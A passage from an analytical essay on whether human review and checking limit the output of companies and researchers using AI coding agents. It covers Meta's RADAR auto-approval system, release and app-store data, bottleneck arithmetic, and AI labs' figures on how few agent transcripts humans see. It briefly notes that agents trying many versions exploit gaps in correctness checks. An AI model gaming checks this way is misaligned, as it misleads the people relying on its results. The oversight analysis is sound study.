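Reviewers struggled to keep up over the same year. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, do not say how far the share fell, so their data can't be compared with the delays at the other company.

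### How Meta decided what people could skip

Meta's response was a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without waiting for a human reviewer. Most AI-written changes have to pass several checks:

1. **Exclusions.** Fixed rules rule out sensitive changes, such as those to code covered by US financial reporting law. A repeated AI task also needs a 60-day record with no production incidents (failures in software that is in use) and few reverts.
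2. **Risk score.** A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. For AI tasks with a good record, the safest 50% of changes can continue. The usual limit for other AI-written changes is the safest 20%.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe or risky categories. It approves the change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
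4. **Delay.** Meta waits for a set time before accepting the change, so that a person can still reject it.

A change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. Changes written by people go through a similar process, but by default only the safest 5% qualify. Those that pass can go into use immediately and get a human review afterwards. Those that also meet stricter criteria need no human review.

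RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. Developers later reverted (undid) RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high. These results are encouraging, but Meta had selected these changes because they were unlikely to cause trouble, so they would probably have had fewer failures whoever reviewed them. A fairer comparison would randomly assign equally low-risk changes to RADAR or a human reviewer.

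Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". That can't be literally true, because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long. Their estimate that changes spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review is easier to interpret, but it has the same problem of comparing different kinds of change.

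Meta uses RADAR to review code according to risk. Its main advantage over informal skimming is that Meta chose in advance which changes people don't need to read, and can tighten the limits if those changes cause incidents. He et al. recommend that companies make this choice explicitly, set targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, and track the code that people no longer read.

### What a steady revert rate can show

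At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and the share for individual developers did not rise after they started using AI. If reviewers had been letting through much worse code, developers would probably have reverted more of it.

He and his colleagues also looked at whether bug fixes followed AI-written pull requests. In the week after an AI-written pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These developers therefore seem to have been busier in general, rather than spending a larger share of their time on repairs.

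Together, these results are good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If a large share of the new code had crashed or broken something obvious, people would probably have noticed and undone it. The results are much weaker evidence that reviewers were still catching the problems they used to catch.

A revert requires somebody to notice the error and decide that undoing the change is the best response. Nobody would revert an evaluation script that tests the wrong questions if everyone believed its 74.0% accuracy figure. Developers may also correct a known error with a new change, or keep code that works but is hard to modify. The study had no data on production incidents and could not match later fixes to the files that needed them.

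Rapid growth in output can also make the revert rate look too low for a while. Suppose a company reverts 2% of its changes, always a month after accepting them. If it accepts 1,000 changes in March and 1,500 in April, it will revert 20 of March's changes in April. Dividing those 20 reverts by April's 1,500 changes gives a rate of only 1.3%, although the changes are no better than before.

The share also counts changes that undo earlier code, without showing whether a person or an AI wrote that code. AI-written code could fail more often while the total share stayed flat, for example if the company got better at testing everything else. Even at a constant rate, about three times as many accepted changes would mean about three times as many failures for people to deal with.

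### Whether users received more software

The company's records did not include releases, so we can't tell from them how much of the extra code reached users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from writing code to releasing it. They combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used AI tools, and compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year were probably using it privately.

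The table gives the estimated combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. (A *commit* is a set of edits that a developer saves together in the project's history.)

| What they counted | Level with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
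| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A single kind of tool has a smaller effect, but it follows the same pattern. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to do the later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is 0.25. This number measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, it can't make up for it at all. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that the two inputs are equally important and that both start at 1. The standard formula is then:

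**final output = (0.5 × AI output^−3 + 0.5 × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)**

If the AI's output doubles and human effort stays the same, final output rises by only 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by just 26%. The example assumes equal weights for simplicity, but with any weights, extra code soon stops helping if nobody has time for the next stage, just as the slow part of a program limits its overall speedup in Amdahl's law.

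Slow review is only one possible reason for the shrinking gains in the table. Most of the shrinkage comes between lines of code and pull requests, before a reviewer would normally see the work. Developers may have been making each change longer, or producing code that they never submitted. Review could help explain the later drop from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, but so could testing and decisions about what to launch. Many teams also release on a fixed schedule, so a team that puts twice as many features into each monthly release gives its users more without increasing the number of releases.

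Counting finished features avoids that last problem. Chen and Stratton, who found that review times rose at firms that adopted agents, also looked at features. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, describes a preliminary version of their research that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. In that version, engineers wrote code faster with no apparent loss of quality, but the companies did not ship significantly more features or shift noticeably toward more valuable work.

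A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest increase, and the data may be too early to show the effect of newer agents. But the result suggests that faster coding alone did little for users at these companies. This is consistent with the idea that review was holding the companies back, but doesn't establish it. Jellyfish suggests that teams may instead have been waiting for decisions about what to build, using the time they saved for more testing, or giving AI mainly low-priority work. These are the company's suggestions, not findings of the study, and Jellyfish sells to companies that want help with this kind of problem. Still, if teams were waiting for decisions, hiring more reviewers would not have produced more features.

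Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used new consumer apps, using data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading free software. The number of new apps rose sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores from mid-2025, rose less on Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of the four.

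A growing share of the new apps failed to reach a modest audience. They may have been worse than earlier ones, or people may need more time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. Much of the code at Meta and at the company with the doubling goal may be of that kind, and app-store ratings wouldn't reflect any benefit from it.

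## When checking is what limits a researcher's output

Companies whose agents wrote far more code released only a little more software, and slow review was just one possible reason. Researchers who work with agents have the same trouble telling what limits their output. Barnes (2026) suggests in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that checking may have replaced programming as the bottleneck. An agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but the researcher may need days or weeks to be convinced that the code is accurate and maintainable.

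This is Barnes's impression as an astronomer, not a measurement. He has also written a program for supervising agents, so he has an interest in the problem. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, reach the same view from a review of recent studies, mostly with medical research in mind. Others think the first limit is computing time, the choice of problems or the agents' ability. Each could be right about a different kind of research, so researchers need a way to find out which limit applies to them.

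### Comparing the next hour

**Checking is the bottleneck if one more hour of it would produce more sound results than one more hour of agent work, computing time or work on ideas.** A sound result is one that the researcher has accepted and that is correct. If wrong results also counted, the researcher could raise their output by accepting everything unread.

In a hypothetical week, the researcher delegates experiments. As before, 40% of deliveries contain a serious error, so 60% of those the researcher checks become sound results. A 3-hour check catches three-quarters of the serious errors.

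| What each delivery needs | Available in a week | Deliveries this allows | Sound results from one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of checking | 15 hours | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2 hours of work on ideas | 12 hours | 6 | 0 |
| 20 hours on the only available machine | 160 hours | 8 | 0 |
| 9 hours of agent work | 108 hours | 12 | 0 |

The researcher can finish checking only five deliveries, which yield three sound results. An extra hour of checking covers a third of another delivery and so adds 0.2 sound results. An extra hour of anything else only adds to the unread work. But after three more hours of checking, the researcher would run out of ideas to test, and more checking time alone would no longer help.

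In this example, the same person does the checking and comes up with the ideas. They have 27 hours a week for both and need 5 hours per delivery, so moving 1.2 hours a week from ideas to checking would let them finish 5.4 deliveries instead of five. Their total time is then the bottleneck. Reducing checking time still helps most, because checking takes 3 of the 5 hours. Halving it would allow 7.7 deliveries a week, while halving the time spent on ideas would allow about 6.8.

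The zeros in the table are too strict for most real projects because one resource can partly replace another. Even when unread work is piling up, an agent could shorten the next check by spending an extra hour comparing the training questions with the test questions. So the researcher should compare the best use of an extra hour of each resource.

Agent hours and human hours also differ in price. In Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, 800 hours of agent work cost $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. An hour from somebody qualified to check that work probably costs several times as much. A researcher deciding what to spend money on should compare the gain per dollar.

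These gains are hard to know in advance, but a researcher can estimate them roughly by changing one thing at a time. They could turn off the agents every Friday for a month. If they still get as many sound results as usual that month, agent work wasn't limiting their output. They could also ask a colleague to check deliveries for a few afternoons and see whether more experiments get finished. A researcher who typically gets only three sound results a week can't conclude much from a single good or bad week.

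### Signs that checking can't keep up

Three signs each suggest, but don't prove, that checking is the bottleneck: finished work is waiting to be checked, agents sit idle until somebody reads their output, and the researcher has begun to accept results unread.

Finished work may be waiting to be checked because nobody cares much about it. If the researcher would be willing to delete half of it, choosing better tasks would help more than reading faster. Idle agents may also be waiting for new instructions rather than for a check. Anthropic reports that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a human, but this covers waiting for instructions, decisions and approvals, so we can't tell from it how much of the wait is for checking.

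Of the signs that checking limits a researcher's output, unread results are the easiest to miss, because accepting them without reading them clears the backlog. Delays at the company that set out to double its engineers' accepted pull requests were shorter in 2026 than at their peak, partly because more changes skipped human review.

A short review queue can also mean that someone has limited what comes in. The blog post *the final bottleneck* describes an open-source project, Pi, that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people. Review might still be the bottleneck for a project like this, even though hardly anything is waiting.

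### When a computer can score the work

Checking is least likely to be the bottleneck when a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, but warns that the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was.

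If an agent tries 500 versions on a task like this, a person would need 1,500 hours to read them all at 3 hours each. Instead, they could spend 10 hours making sure that the timing and the correctness checks are sound, and 3 hours reading the fastest version. After that, an extra hour of checking would add very little, while an extra hour of agent work or computing might produce a faster version.

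Those 10 hours matter because an agent that tries hundreds of versions is likely to find any gap in the checks. For example, a version that skips a tenth of the training data would run faster and still pass checks that only test whether the trained model gives sensible answers.

Lotz and Wenzel also think agents help most where people can specify the right behavior in advance and test for it automatically. One of their examples is SPARK, a system from Cologne in which a language model proposes tissue features that might matter medically and writes code to measure them. SPARK ran each piece of code on ten small sections of a tissue image, and if the code failed, another agent could revise it up to three times. These trials showed whether the code ran and how long it took, but not whether a feature meant anything medically. SPARK also relied on tissue that pathologists had already labeled,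 which took considerable expert work before any agent started.

The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment also had a score, which made checking much less work. They worked in parallel, shared what they found and decided what to try next without waiting for a person to read every attempt. Without a score, somebody might have had to check all 800 hours of their work. At the rate in the earlier supervision example, 3 hours of checking for every 9 hours of agent work, this would have taken about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The two human researchers spent about a week on their own attempt.

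People still had to decide that the problem was worth solving and that the score measured progress on it. Someone also has to check how the agents earned any score, because an agent that obtains the correct answers can score well without discovering anything. Anthropic's trial on larger models showed that a method with a good score may not work as well elsewhere.

A researcher can reuse a scoring script once they have checked it. Lotz and Wenzel compare this to a laboratory analyzer, which staff test against reference samples and then use without rechecking every result. They point out that this works because the analyzer always does the same job, whereas an agent gets a different task each time.

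### When experiments wait for computers

Some experiments need little human work but a lot of computing. If a set of training runs takes four days on the only available machine and the results take three hours to check, the researcher has less than six hours of checking to do in a week. Checking the results faster won't make the next runs finish sooner.

Checking the setup before the runs start is more useful. If a mistake in the setup ruins 20% of these experiments, and an hour of reading beforehand would catch half of the mistakes, that hour saves an average of 10% of four days, or 9.6 hours of computing. This is far more than an extra hour on the machine would add, so checking still limits the output of a researcher who skips this step. A second hour of reading would probably catch fewer mistakes, and eventually more computing would be more useful than more reading.

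According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power is one limit on the company's research and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the week after August 7, 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, to more secure systems. The computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% that week. Use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

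OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as we would expect if computing power were scarce. But a company that has already paid for its computers has a reason to keep them busy, even with less valuable experiments. The figures don't show how many useful results the switch produced, or whether anybody had time to study them.

OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Agents may have helped, but the company notes that its computing power had grown as well.

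### When only an expert can judge

On open-ended questions, checking is much more likely to limit a researcher's output. When Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers to grade agents' papers on questions the researchers had studied for months, each review took days. The agents could have started another paper in that time, but that paper would have needed an equally knowledgeable reviewer. Few people have that knowledge, and a junior colleague can't simply take over some of the reviewing.

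The experts who check the work usually also choose what to study, so choosing problems, rather than checking, could be what limits their output. Anthropic says that working with highly capable models has led to far more new ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. Ideas don't seem to be scarce there, so the limit may be deciding which ones deserve attention.

Choosing problems poorly also wastes checking time. If only one in five of a researcher's questions matters, and each answer takes 3 hours to check, they spend 15 hours checking for every answer that matters. If they chose better and two in five mattered, this would fall to 7.5 hours. So even a researcher with many unread results may do better to spend an hour deciding which questions to drop than to spend it checking.

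Agents are beginning to help with smaller choices. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher took a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025.

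These percentages would be lower for ordinary decisions, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher doesn't know which kind of moment they are in, so they still have to judge the suggestion. Choosing the next step in a session is also a much smaller decision than choosing a research problem. Anthropic thinks Claude's judgment about goals could improve the way its other abilities have.

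Lotz and Wenzel doubt that any fixed set of criteria can capture how much a research question matters to patients, a field or society. They also worry that if young researchers delegate all analysis design to agents, there may eventually be fewer people who can check it, since a person who has never designed an analysis can't judge whether an agent has done it properly.

The limit may also lie outside the research group. Lotz and Wenzel report that journals and conferences are running out of reviewers and that funders are struggling to handle a surge in proposals, which AI makes faster to write. A researcher who produces twice as many sound papers may therefore just wait longer for other people to check them.

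### What AI laboratories say about their own work

Anthropic and OpenAI probably have the most experience with this, but their accounts are self-reported. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that human code review had become "a new bottleneck" as the company produced more code. Its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

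In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticized a different Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February risk report, for its sample size, its framing and the way Anthropic asked the questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

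A second account, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, came out in September. It covers the share of the company's AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this research in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it could do most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard way to make these measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

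People can read very little of what agents do, and no realistic number of extra reviewers could read everything. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reached a person. Business Today reports that the system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. **People therefore saw about one transcript in every one to two million through this process.** This process oversees what agents do on the company's systems, so the researchers who requested the work may well have checked the results separately.

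According to OpenAI's figures, by mid-August agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work, or about 25 hours, for every day of human work. If every 3 hours of agent work took an hour to check, as in the supervision example, each person would have to spend more than 8 hours a day checking. Some agents watch training runs, which may leave little to check. Even so, OpenAI's researchers must be checking most agent work faster than this, or not checking all of it.

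OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, **more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours had needed at least one human intervention**. This figure leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear. The need for intervention suggests that the agents' ability is a limit too. OpenAI doesn't say how long the interventions took, and a one-line correction counts the same as an hour of debugging. Both take time that people could otherwise spend checking finished work.

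Agents seem to have removed one bottleneck at OpenAI. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the new bottlenecks. High-level planning still accounts for very little of what its agents write, and people decide which ideas and results to pursue.

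Neither company reports in its account how many more sound results it got when it added reviewers, computers or agents. Outside assessors may eventually be able to find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's own researchers had access to this evidence and were still quite uncertain how to interpret it.
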